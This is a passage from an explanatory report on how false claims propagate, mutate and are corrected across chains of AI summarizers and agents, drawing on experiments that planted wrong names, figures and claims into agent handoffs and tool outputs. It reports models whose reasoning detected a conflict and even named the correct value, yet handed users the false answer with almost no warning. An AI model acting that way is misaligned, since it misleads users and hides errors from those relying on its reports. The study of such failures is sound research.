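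Most of the change came in the first step, and the stories then stayed fairly stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary is therefore enough to show the bias. Their chains had only three steps, so they couldn't see whether slower changes would follow.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 texts written by people and told the models either to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

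They wanted to know whether different starting texts end up alike. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of the chain, p₅₀, from the value at the start, p₀:

p₅₀ = I + s · p₀

If s is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain brings every text closer to the same value, I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. For length, suppose I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. The attractor is then 500 characters. A text of 1,500 characters shrinks to 700 after one chain and 540 after a second, while a text of 300 characters grows to 460 and then 492.

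The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest when the model was told to continue the text and weakest when it was told only to rephrase it, the instruction closest to summarizing. Toxic language had the strongest attractor of the four properties and quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

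Measures of length, tone and difficulty don't show what happens to a particular fact, since two texts can match on all three and disagree about what a bridge cost. Ghafouri and Ferrara's 2026 experiment counted facts over 100 handoffs and found a similar pattern of change followed by stability. It also suggests that the first step is less decisive than the three-step chains implied. Most hedges were gone after one handoff, but dates and names kept disappearing for much longer.

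The newer results also suggest that negative content doesn't always survive better than positive content. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments started with social media posts about a change of job, each written to express one emotion. After 100 handoffs, a judge model still identified the original emotion in 96 percent of the anxious posts, 94 percent of the angry ones and 89 percent of the joyful ones, but in only 4 percent of the disgusted ones. When the last model call rewrote the anxious posts for a human reader, the share judged anxious fell to 27 percent, and most of the others read as hopeful.

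Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted details in stories, not the overall mood of a post, so this doesn't refute them. But it does make their list a set of hypotheses about current models. The assumption that a frightening falsehood will outlast a cheerful one could easily be wrong for a particular model and prompt.

### The bridge falsehood in three versions

The experiments above used mostly true content, so applying their results to false claims is an inference. It assumes that a summarizer without access to the source usually can't distinguish a plausible wrong figure from a right one, and so treats both the same way.

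Suppose the county's report contains the false cost of 6.8 million dollars in one of the following forms, and mentions the cost nowhere else.

When the claim is a headline figure, it opens the report: "The county has spent 6.8 million dollars on repairs to Mill Lane bridge." This version should last longest. It resembles the 4.7 million dollars in the library article, which was still present in more than half of the chains after 100 handoffs, and a program that trims the end of the report won't remove it. If the number is dropped, a description based on it, such as "expensive repairs", may remain.

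When the 6.8 million dollar figure is a side detail, it comes at the end of the last sentence: "Two council members have asked for a review of the contract, which the finance office lists at 6.8 million dollars." Most chains would probably lose it within a few handoffs, just as the 35 jobs seem to have dropped out of the library text late in its chain. A hard length limit would make that even more likely.

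It is harder to predict what will happen to the hedged remark, "One council member said the final cost may have reached 6.8 million dollars." In the library chains, hedges and people's arguments both had a half-life of one handoff, so the whole remark will most likely disappear early. But sums of money tend to last, and this is the only cost in the report. A summarizer might keep the number and drop the council member and the "may", leaving "repairs cost 6.8 million dollars". That claim would then be as likely to survive as a headline figure. This outcome is less likely, but it would be worse for the reader than the remark surviving intact.

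The falsehood of a claim could affect whether summarizers keep it, even if none of them doubts it. A summarizer could reasonably skip the true cost overrun of 5 percent, but the false overrun of 70 percent is more newsworthy, so it might survive more often than the true figure would have in the same sentence. Comparing these runs with their clean twins, which contain the true figure, would show whether it does.

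## Why a summarizer passes a false claim on, and when it corrects it

The predictions for the bridge report assume that a summarizer treats a plausible false figure like a true one. Relevant experiments seem to disagree. In one, a wrong name lasted through three handoffs in nearly every chain. In another, each new agent corrected or weakened more than half of the claims the researchers tracked. Differences in the models' information and instructions explain most of the disagreement.

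### What a correction needs

A model can correct a false claim only if it has contrary information from its input or training, detects the conflict, and interprets its task as allowing a change. A good summary of a novel about a city on the moon doesn't point out that no such city exists, and a model that summarizes a news report may likewise stick to the report even when it has reason to doubt it.

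When all three conditions hold, a model can correct a false claim, but it can still replace one false figure with another.

In the bridge chain, nothing from stage 2 onward contradicts the false claim. Public works sometimes run 70 percent over budget, and a model is unlikely to have learned in training what this county paid. The model would have no conflict to detect, so even telling it to fix any errors wouldn't help.

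Suppose the text also gave the true overrun of 5 percent. A budget of 4 million, a cost of 6.8 million and an overrun of 5 percent can't all be right, so a careful model could detect an error, but it couldn't tell which number to change. Lowering the cost to 4.2 million would make the three consistent. So would raising the budget to about 6.5 million or the overrun to 70 percent, but either of those would make a true number false.

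### A wrong name with nothing to contradict it

In Zeng's injection experiment, a program swapped one name in a relayed briefing, and the model relaying it had almost no information that contradicted the false name. Each of the 40 briefs described a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery. Their invented facts included who was responsible for what, deadlines, quantities, prerequisites and forbidden steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, relayed the briefs in five formats, from free prose to a fixed set of labeled fields.

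In one brief, the program changed the owner of a ticket from Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. Such wrong names survived the remaining three handoffs in 83 to 100 percent of chains. In matching runs without the change, the true name survived in 86 to 100 percent, and within each format the two rates differed by only a few percentage points.

If the model had been dropping the wrong name because it was wrong, that name should have disappeared more often than the true one. The format that lost the wrong name most often also lost the most facts overall, so the missing names look like ordinary copying failures. With only 28 to 37 chains per format, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

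The wrong name did not detectably damage the other eleven facts in any format. Such damage would include the model assigning someone else's role to Hassan Petrov. The experiment could rule out large effects better in some formats than in others. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the damage was zero for the fixed fields and 13 percentage points for free prose.

The experiment doesn't show how often models correct errors they could detect, because the brief held no clue to the right name. The instruction to copy everything would also have discouraged the model from correcting the name, even if it had been able to.

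Zeng's finding that other facts were undamaged may not hold for the bridge chain either. Zeng chose a name that no other fact depended on, and notes that errors could still spread from facts that others depend on. The cost of a repair is such a fact, because a later stage can use it to calculate an overrun.

The injection experiment tested only the weak model. In separate runs without injected errors, a much stronger model preserved at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six handoffs, so it would probably have copied the wrong name at least as reliably.

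### False reports on familiar and unfamiliar documents

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the amount of contrary information varied. They asked an agent to summarize three documents identified by title. For each document, the agent could call a sub-agent, which returned only a five-sentence summary. The agent then wrote its own summaries for the user. This is a summarizer chain with one handoff, in which the second summarizer cannot see the original documents.

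The 45 documents were 15 well-known papers from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends), 15 nineteenth-century novels, and 15 papers published after every model's cutoff. The researchers replaced one main claim in each sub-agent's summary with a false one. For example, the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, says that the design uses convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

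Over 14 models, the false claim appeared in 40.1 percent of the agents' summaries. That seems to mean that the agents resisted it most of the time, but they often left out or blurred true claims too. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also report how often the corresponding true claim reached the user when the sub-agent's summary was correct, which serves as a clean twin run:

| Documents | True claim kept | False claim adopted | Difference |
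|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from before the cutoff | 77.2 percent | 25.8 percent | 51.4 points |
| Novels | 60.0 percent | 33.0 percent | 27.0 points |
| Papers from after the cutoff | 67.2 percent | 58.2 percent | 9.0 points |

Agents adopted false claims almost as often as true ones when the papers were unfamiliar, but much less often when the papers were famous, most likely because the models had learned what those papers say. The differences don't show whether an agent that avoided a false claim restored the true one or wrote nothing on the matter. The judge model also missed 5 of the 30 adoptions that people identified in a sample, so the figures in the middle column are probably somewhat too low.

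The researchers also added a false claim while leaving all the true ones in place. The agents repeated the added claim less often, in 27.3 percent of summaries, possibly because an extra claim is easier to leave out than the main one.

In a related test, the agent had to answer a multiple-choice question about a long text using a sub-agent's reading report. Yang and colleagues changed one decisive sentence of the report so that it supported a wrong option. Seven models chose that option 94.7 percent of the time, whereas with correct reports they gave the right answer 99.2 percent of the time. Most of the apparent resistance to false claims disappeared when the agent had to commit to an answer and could not simply leave the claim out, as a summarizer can.

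The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemma-4-31B repeated only 0.7 percent of the false claims about novels, but 51.3 percent of those about new papers. GPT-OSS-20B repeated 71.7 percent of the false claims about novels. Either it had learned much less about the books or it made less use of what it had learned.

To distinguish between these explanations, Yang and colleagues looked at the documents for which a model had given the true claim in at least two of three attempts without a sub-agent. The contrary information was almost certainly available in these cases. The agents still adopted the false claim 26.8 percent of the time on average, and GPT-OSS-20B did so 33.0 percent of the time.

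### Detecting a conflict and repeating the claim anyway

A model with the right information may fail to connect it with the false claim, or may detect the conflict and repeat the claim anyway. Yang and colleagues found signs of the second problem in two other tasks, where agents answered factual questions with a search engine or did arithmetic by running code. As with the summaries, they altered what the tool returned.

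A model can adopt a false claim from search results even when it answers correctly without them. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other strong models adopted the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without a search.

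Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer. Yang and colleagues examined this text in runs where the final answer was the false one:

| Model and task | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code | 87.9 percent | 73.0 percent |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code | 96.0 percent | 64.2 percent |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 49.9 percent | 17.6 percent |
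| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 59.3 percent | 28.5 percent |

The first column probably overstates how often the models detected the false value, because the judge also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. The second column, which is stronger evidence, shows that in most of the arithmetic runs the model's reasoning contained the right number, but the model then gave the user the wrong one. The figures were much lower for the GPT models, but the researchers could see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

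Users would rarely have learned of these conflicts. Across all models, 4.2 percent of the final answers containing a false result included a warning about it, and most of the warnings came from one model. Without that model, the share was 1.5 percent.

Another comparison suggests that how a model interprets its task matters. The researchers instructed the arithmetic agents to use the code tool to solve the problem, and six models adopted 40.2 percent of its false results. When the researchers put the same wrong number in the user's message instead, the models adopted only 1.8 percent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two situations differ in other ways too, but the models' ability to do arithmetic was the same in both, so a lack of contrary information can't explain the gap.

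For the document summaries, the source of the false claim made little difference. The models adopted 39.0 percent of false claims when the summaries came from a sub-agent and 36.7 percent when the same summaries came from the user. This may be because a model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't check a summary against a paper it doesn't have.

The researchers did not examine the models' reasoning about document summaries, so the idea that a summarizer often detects a false claim and still repeats it is an inference from results on search and arithmetic tasks. It seems plausible, because a summary is supposed to agree with its input, and a model has less reason to object when asked to summarize than when asked a question with one right answer.

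### What an instruction to correct achieves

If models leave errors uncorrected because their task doesn't seem to allow corrections, telling them to correct errors should help. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 mathematics questions in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*. They altered correct equations to imitate common human mistakes, such as swapping two numbers or using the wrong operation, and put the false equations in the user's message. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. The models could therefore work out the right answer, though the message didn't give it.

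| What the model did about the false equations | No instruction to correct | Told to correct errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected them accurately | 9.75 percent | 48.25 percent |
| Tried, but left or introduced an error | 4.75 percent | 34.75 percent |
| Made no attempt | 85.50 percent | 17.00 percent |

The instruction helped a great deal, but the models gave an accurate correction less than half the time and still followed the false equations in 31 percent of cases.

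Feng and colleagues think that models treat what a user writes as something to follow. To test this, they also told the models to follow all the information they received, true or not. The models then followed the false equations 37.75 percent of the time, slightly less than the 41.75 percent with no instruction, so they behaved about the same by default as when told to accept everything.

Another experiment suggests the same. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on about a thousand examples in which the first step of the answer corrects the false equation. Its accuracy on questions with false equations rose from 85.6 to 95.1 percent. The model could already solve these questions, so the training probably mainly changed how it responded to an error in its input.

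Encouraging a model to correct errors can do harm if the model can't find the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the experiment, attempted corrections in 2.25 percent of cases without the instruction and 51.5 percent with it. Nearly all of the attempts were wrong, and its accuracy fell. A weak summarizer told to fix errors might likewise replace one false claim with another.

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and stronger models would surely do better. Feng and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering lost less accuracy to the false equations, but still lost between 4.3 and 20 percent.

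Yang and colleagues tried a similar instruction with newer models and document summaries, telling agents to compare each report's main claim with their existing knowledge. For novels, adoption of false claims fell from 33.0 to 11.4 percent. For papers published after the cutoff, it fell only from 58.2 to 54.1 percent, as one would expect if the models had almost nothing to compare the claims with. For famous older papers, it also fell only slightly, from 25.8 to 21.8 percent, which is harder to explain. Perhaps the claims that still got through concerned material the models had never learned well.

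This instruction can make results worse when the input is correct. With correct reports about novels, the share of true claims that reached the user fell from 60.0 to 49.5 percent, so some of the drop in false claims may have come from agents using the reports less in general. In the mathematics experiment, telling GPT-4o-mini to correct errors lowered its accuracy on error-free questions from 98.0 to 96.1 percent.

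Copying is a reasonable default for a summarizer because most of the claims it receives are true, and some will conflict with its training only because they are newer. If a summarizer learned the name of a company's previous chief executive in training, an instruction to correct errors could cause it to replace the right name with the old one.

### Agents that revise general-knowledge answers

The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' study were better placed to correct errors than most summarizers. They answered questions about ten well-known topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, and their task was to revise earlier answers. The models had probably learned a good deal about these topics in training.

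The researchers followed individual claims from each agent's answer to the next and sorted them by what happened:

| Fate of the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8 percent | 38.6 percent | 35.2 percent |
| False claim weakened | 18.5 percent | 20.4 percent | 19.4 percent |
| False claim kept | 24.7 percent | 17.9 percent | 21.3 percent |
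| False claim amplified | 8.9 percent | 5.6 percent | 7.3 percent |
| Deleted | 10.6 percent | 12.1 percent | 11.4 percent |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4 percent | 4.1 percent | 3.8 percent |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1 percent | 1.3 percent | 1.6 percent |

Correction and weakening together account for 54.6 percent of the claims. Another 15.2 percent fall under deletion or "overcorrection", the paper's term for damage to true claims in the second-to-last group.

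The matching method may inflate the number of corrections. A program paired each claim with the claim closest in meaning in the next answer, then compared their error scores. Suppose the first answer gives a wrong date for the fall of Rome, and the second omits the date but correctly names the last emperor. If the program scores the two claims as similar enough, it will count a correction even though the agent deleted the false date.

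The models had also made these errors themselves. Jamshidi and colleagues' experimental design includes chains with injected errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports no results for either. It therefore doesn't show whether models would correct a false claim introduced from outside, such as an altered figure, as easily.

A more basic problem is that the main experiment used the models in a fixed order, with DeepSeek-V3 always second. When an agent did better than the one before it, it may have corrected that agent's errors, or it may have been a model that would have made fewer errors anyway.

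The comparison between chain lengths has the same weakness. The error score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. The paper attributes the larger fall to the greater depth, but the chains of three also ended with a different model.

A separate set of three-agent chains, which used the same models in different orders, helps to distinguish these effects. The next table compares each model's average in the main experiment with its results when it wrote last in those chains:

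| Model | Position in the main experiment | Error score there | Error score when last | Factual accuracy there | Factual accuracy when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | First | 0.418 | 0.326 to 0.338 | 0.792 | 0.789 to 0.791 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Second | 0.349 | 0.286 to 0.304 | 0.787 | 0.776 to 0.781 |
| Llama 3 70B | Third | 0.272 | 0.263 to 0.271 | 0.769 | 0.769 to 0.772 |

DeepSeek-V3, like GPT-5.3, had lower error scores when it wrote later in the chain, so earlier answers seem to help. The paper doesn't give the number of chains behind each order, but the improvements are much larger than the random variation appears to be. The main experiment's order was also run in this set, where it ended at 0.263, compared with 0.272 in the main experiment.

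Depth alone can't account for the whole fall from 0.422 to 0.272, however. Even in last place, GPT-5.3 scored well above Llama.

The drop in factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769 mostly reflects the change of model. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute it to the suppression of errors, because agents that revise an answer also lose some of its correct details. But GPT-5.3 was about as accurate in last place as in first, and Llama had the lowest accuracy in every order that ended with it. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by about a percentage point when it moved from second to third, so repeated revision may reduce accuracy slightly.

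### Why the results differ

The experiments used different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Their conditions, however, explain much of the pattern:

| Experiment | Contrary information | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, wrong name | None | Copy everything | Wrong name survived in 83 to 100 percent of chains |
| Yang and colleagues, new papers | Little | Summarize | False claims did 9 points worse than true ones |
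| Yang and colleagues, famous papers | Often available | Summarize | False claims did 51 points worse than true ones |
| Feng and colleagues, no instruction to correct | Within the model's ability to work out | Solve the problem | Model corrected about 10 percent accurately |
| Feng and colleagues, told to correct | Within the model's ability to work out | Solve the problem and correct errors | Model corrected about 48 percent accurately |
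| Jamshidi and colleagues | Usually available | Revise an answer | Agents corrected or weakened about 55 percent of claims |

A model can avoid a false claim without correcting it, which helps explain why two of these results seem inconsistent. Without any instruction to correct errors, the agents with famous papers avoided most false claims, while the models with mathematics questions corrected hardly any. In the mathematics experiment, models followed the false equations 41.75 percent of the time and corrected or tried to correct them 14.5 percent of the time. In many of the other cases, they apparently solved the problem in their own way and didn't mention the error. A summarizer can similarly leave out a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. This protects the reader from the false claim but doesn't give them the true version or a warning.

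Most summarizer chains run in conditions closer to those for the wrong name or the new papers. News reports, court files and an agent's own work history consist mostly of facts that are recent, private or too minor for a model to have learned. Summarizers are usually told to shorten the text, and later stages often lack the original. A false claim about such facts should therefore survive about as often as a true claim of the same kind.

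Company accounts may be an exception, since Singh and Pawar's pipeline corrected about a quarter of its altered figures. The contrary information, which the bridge report lacks, could have come from the models' training or from related numbers in the text, but the overall correction rate can't show which.

A summarizer may also treat two errors in the same text differently. If the bridge report said the county had spent 6.8 million dollars repairing damage from a flood in the year 3024, a model would have good reason to change or drop the date but no reason to change the cost.

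## How a false claim changes form along the chain

A summarizer may change a false cost into something else even when nothing prompts it to correct the error. In the invented Mill Lane chain, the stage 2 summary gave the false cost of $6.8 million, and the stage 4 summary contained no number. Three kinds of change happened in between, and each affects what someone would need to catch the error.

### From a cost to an overrun to an explanation

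At stage 3, the summarizer turned the cost into an overrun, which is simple arithmetic:

overrun = (cost − budget) / budget

The overrun is 5 percent with the true cost and 70 percent with the false one. The false cost is 62 percent too high, but the overrun computed from it is 14 times the true overrun, because an overrun is a small difference between two larger numbers. Even a cost of 4.4 million, less than 5 percent above the true figure, would double the overrun to 10 percent.

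The computed figure is also harder to check. Anyone with the county's report can compare 6.8 million with 4.2 million directly. To check "70 percent over budget", they have to find the cost and the budget, then redo the calculation.

The stage 3 summary then gave the false overrun a cause. The county engineer had said that corroded bearings may have caused an overrun of 200,000 dollars. The summary attributes an overrun of 2.8 million dollars to them, which nobody at the county suggested. The council members' real request for a review now looks like a reaction to runaway spending. A fact-checker could confirm that the bearings were corroded and that council members want a review, and still miss the error.

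Language models readily justify wrong answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) built three sets of questions on which models often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one more false claim. GPT-4 identified 87 percent of its false claims as incorrect when it was given them separately, so it often had the information needed to avoid them. The models in this study were justifying their own answers, and a summarizer that explains a figure from an earlier stage may behave differently.

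The third change removed the attribution to the county engineer and the word "possibly". Without them, readers could not tell whom to ask about the explanation or how much weight to put on it.

### Detection in a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar tested whether errors become harder to detect as they change form. They took 150 FinanceBench questions about company filings, dropped ten that produced no numbers to alter, and ran the other 140 through their researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer. All four roles used GPT-4o-mini. After the researcher's stage, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

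Both GPT-4o and a program then checked the text after every stage. GPT-4o, told to act as a forensic auditor, flagged suspicious claims without seeing any source. The program compared numbers in the text with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered output.

| Text examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the matching program | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
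| Stage 1, researcher | 72.0 percent | 91.9 percent | 97.7 percent |
| Stage 2, analyst | 60.4 percent | 73.1 percent | 84.4 percent |
| Stage 3, writer | 53.2 percent | 65.0 percent | 76.3 percent |
| Stage 4, reviewer | 50.9 percent | 67.1 percent | 76.3 percent |

The largest drop came at the analyst's stage, where raw figures become yearly changes and ratios. The reviewer's stage made little difference, probably because the reviewer checks the report for consistency and doesn't transform it much.

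Without the source, a judge model must judge a number mostly by its plausibility. Singh and Pawar's second experiment tested how well this works by giving four more models the stage 1 text, which still had the altered figures in raw form. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7 percent and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0 percent. GPT-4o's 72.0 percent is in the middle of this range.

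The four models detected altered percentages most easily, catching 71 to 98 percent of them, compared with 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar call dollar amounts the hardest type, although three of the four models did worse on the other large numbers, of which there were only 27. Their explanation for the dollar amounts is still convincing, since the altered Boeing cost, for example, is well within what such a company might spend.

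These rates would be easier to interpret if the paper also reported how many correct figures the judge models flagged. A model that flagged every number would catch 100 percent of the errors, so part of the gap between Llama and Qwen could come from how readily each one flags numbers.

### Did the undetected figures survive?

Neither instrument flagged 82 of the 346 altered figures (23.7 percent) in the final text. Singh and Pawar describe these as surviving completely undetected, which is true only if the figures, or false claims derived from them, were still in the text. The paper doesn't say that the count excludes figures the writer left out. An omitted figure would have left nothing to flag, so it could have been counted as undetected.

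The paper's third experiment, mainly a test of checks between stages, also tracked whether each altered figure was still present. When the pipeline ran without checks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role, the program found 96.8 percent of the altered figures after stage 1, 92.2 percent after stage 2, 65.9 percent after stage 3 and 60.7 percent at the end. The first value is below 100 because the program couldn't match some figures written in different units. More than a third of the figures were gone from the final reports.

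Losses on that scale could explain the whole decline in GPT-4o's detection rate. If a judge catches 72 of 100 altered figures and a random 29 of the 100 then disappear from the text, an equally good judge will catch about 51, which is what Singh and Pawar measured at stage 4.

Disappearance probably explains only part of the drop in detection. In the third experiment, nearly all the figures were still there after the analyst's stage, where detection fell most in the first experiment. In 23 cases, the instruments also flagged an error, missed it at a later stage and then flagged it again. A deleted figure is unlikely to come back, so in most of these cases the error was presumably in the text all along.

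The results of the first and third experiments also don't quite match. At least one instrument flagged 76.3 percent of the errors in the first experiment's final text, but only 60.7 percent of the altered figures were still present at the end of the third. GPT-4o-mini may have kept more figures than Gemini did, or the instruments may sometimes have flagged something other than the altered figure, such as a percentage derived from it or even a correct number.

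The 23.7 percent is most safely read as the share of errors that neither instrument flagged at the end. The share that could still mislead a reader without either instrument flagging it is probably lower, because some of the 82 errors had likely vanished or been corrected. Subtracting every figure that vanished could make the share too low, since a figure can disappear and leave a false percentage behind, as happened at stage 3 of the bridge chain. To find the actual share, someone would have to sort the 82 cases by hand into figures still present, figures that survived only in derived claims, corrections and deletions.

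A change of form can also expose an error. In Singh and Pawar's table, the instruments missed 2.3 percent of the altered figures at stage 1, about eight figures, and flagged them only later, although they write that every altered figure was detectable at stage 1. Some of those later flags may have been false alarms, but a derived claim can be more conspicuous than the figure behind it. An editor might well question an overrun of 70 percent without questioning a cost of 6.8 million.

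### How rewriting changes certainty

A change in certainty is harder to score than a change in a number, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini compare each original text with its rewrite. The two texts were unlabeled, and the model rated on a five-point scale which one expressed the main finding with greater certainty. It rated every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two ratings favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

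The judge was checked against 129 people on 240 pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers correlated with the average human opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. So the judge is at least as reliable as one person, but people often disagree on this task.

Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Even simple paraphrasing often changed how certain a sentence sounded:

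| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, by model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5 to 64.0 percent |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3 to 75.3 percent |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3 to 38.3 percent |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5 to 26.8 percent |

Claims generally became firmer, with some exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them, and both it and GPT-5.4-nano weakened scientific sentences about as often as they strengthened them.

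The imbalance was larger when the models worked on whole academic abstracts, in tasks that included summarization. Depending on the model, 11.3 to 22.7 percent of the claims became firmer, 3.1 to 11.3 times as many as became less firm. For these longer texts, the judge also had to find each claim's counterpart in the output, and Belem and colleagues haven't tested that step against people as thoroughly.

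They also found no meaningful relationship between a model's opinion of a scientific claim and how the model changed the claim's certainty. If that also holds for false claims, a summarizer that doubts a claim might still drop the "may" from it.

The researchers had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but radiology sentences kept becoming more certain in later rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five, while the share it had made less certain stayed roughly the same. The radiology sentences may have kept changing because they had about three times as many words expressing uncertainty, so more of those words were left to remove after the first rewrite.

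### Losing the caveat or losing the whole claim

A paraphrase normally keeps the claim, so the main risk is losing the caveat. A short summary may drop both. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) measured these outcomes separately for 60 claims, each with a caveat about its reliability. A model had to compress eight notes, one of which contained the claim, into 25 words. A model that saw only this summary then judged whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with a caveat or was left out.

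When the caveat was in parentheses, Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the claim 52 percent of the time, turned it into plain fact 28 percent of the time and kept the caveat 21 percent of the time (figures are rounded). More than half of the claims that survived had therefore lost their caveat. A labeled field for certainty reduced the share of claims turned into plain fact to 11 percent.

This suggests that it isn't rare for a summarizer to keep the number from the hedged version of the false bridge claim but drop the "may", which is the worse outcome.

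Ordinary accuracy checks can miss the loss of a caveat. *FACTWASH* (2026), which presents a tool for catching such losses, notes that a factuality metric scores the rewritten claim as correct because its content still matches the source. Some handoffs also leave no place to record doubt. In the examples in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), one agent has to pass on a single answer or fill in a single field, even if it was choosing between several possibilities. If the researcher agent in a pipeline enters 6.8 in a field called "cost", the analyst agent can't tell whether it was sure of the number.

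Losing a hedge can change what later models do. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory tools, which store facts from conversations for later use. Given a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, both tools recorded the promotion as plain fact in every trial. In a separate test, five models decided whether to approve Alice's access requests using a false one-line note about her status. Each model wrongly approved 81 percent of her requests when the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, but between 0 and 40 percent when it said she was "probably" one.

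Adding that "a user states" the claim made almost no difference for four of the five models. The scenarios were artificial and built around a single decision, but they suggest that "may" could affect a later stage more than "the county engineer said" does. However, most of the models responded to the hedge "reportedly" much as they did to a flat statement.

Attributions matter more to human readers, and they also tend to get lost. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, the starting text presented three perspectives on data privacy as views that people hold. After 100 handoffs, an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives remained, counted by keywords. A judge model rated the texts on a scale from 1 (views that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework), and the average rating rose from 1.33 to 3.29. A statement like "some people argue that privacy builds trust" tends to become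 "trust is a key factor". If the argument were false, readers would no longer know that it was only one side's opinion.

### Why claims can get firmer while texts become more moderate

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested certainty directly, and their result seems to contradict the general trend toward firmer claims. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very hedged ("might be considered") to extreme ("mathematical fact"), with assertiveness scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 10-point scale starting at 0. They ran each text through 100 chains of 100 handoffs, using the same instruction as for the library article.

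By the end of the chain, the ten texts' average scores were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The four most hedged texts had gained 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive had lost 1.29 to 2.60. Some of that loss may have come from deleted content. The ten versions were supposed to contain the same facts, but the most assertive one adds that sweeteners "have eliminated the need for sugar entirely", and dropping that sentence would probably lower the score without softening any other claim.

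How strong the original claim was explains much of the contradiction. Moving claims toward a moderate level of certainty makes hedged claims firmer and extreme claims weaker, and Belem and colleagues found both changes. Four of their five models strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences and weakened 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones.

That still leaves an imbalance, because the two groups were the same size. The most certain sentences in scientific papers may not be very extreme, and probably none of them resembles the sweetener text that calls doubt "pure delusion". Suppose a confident scientific sentence would score 5 on the sweetener scale and a hedged one 2.5. If both moved to 4.4, the hedged sentence would rise by 1.9 points and the confident one would fall by only 0.6, a drop that a judge could easily score as no difference. This explanation is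 a guess, since nobody has scored both sets of texts on the same scale.

A text can also sound moderate overall even though one of its claims has become too certain. In the third bridge summary, "because of corroded bearings" is more certain than anything the engineer said, but the summary's tone would not strike a reader as overconfident.

A false claim can gain authority when a summarizer restates it in moderate language, whether the original was tentative or exaggerated. The summarizer might drop the "may" from a rumor that the bridge may have cost 6.8 million dollars. It might also turn a rant about the county squandering an outrageous 6.8 million on one tiny bridge into "repairs cost 6.8 million dollars", which removes the ranting that would have put careful readers on their guard. A false claim can also influence a later text that never restates it, which leaves no sentence whose certainty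 could be scored.

### How readers judged the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested how people respond to this moderate tone. About 200 participants each read a hedged and an assertive text about sweeteners, either in the original versions or after 100 handoffs and a final rewrite for human readers. They rated the texts from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
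|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

The relayed versions did better on all of these measures, but they didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners. The willingness rating stayed at 3.33 for the assertive text and fell from 2.93 to 2.53 for the hedged one, a drop that could be due to chance.

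The readers may have been right to trust a moderate version more, since the originals were deliberately too timid or too forceful. The researchers also didn't plant a false claim, so the survey can't show whether relaying makes people more likely to believe one.

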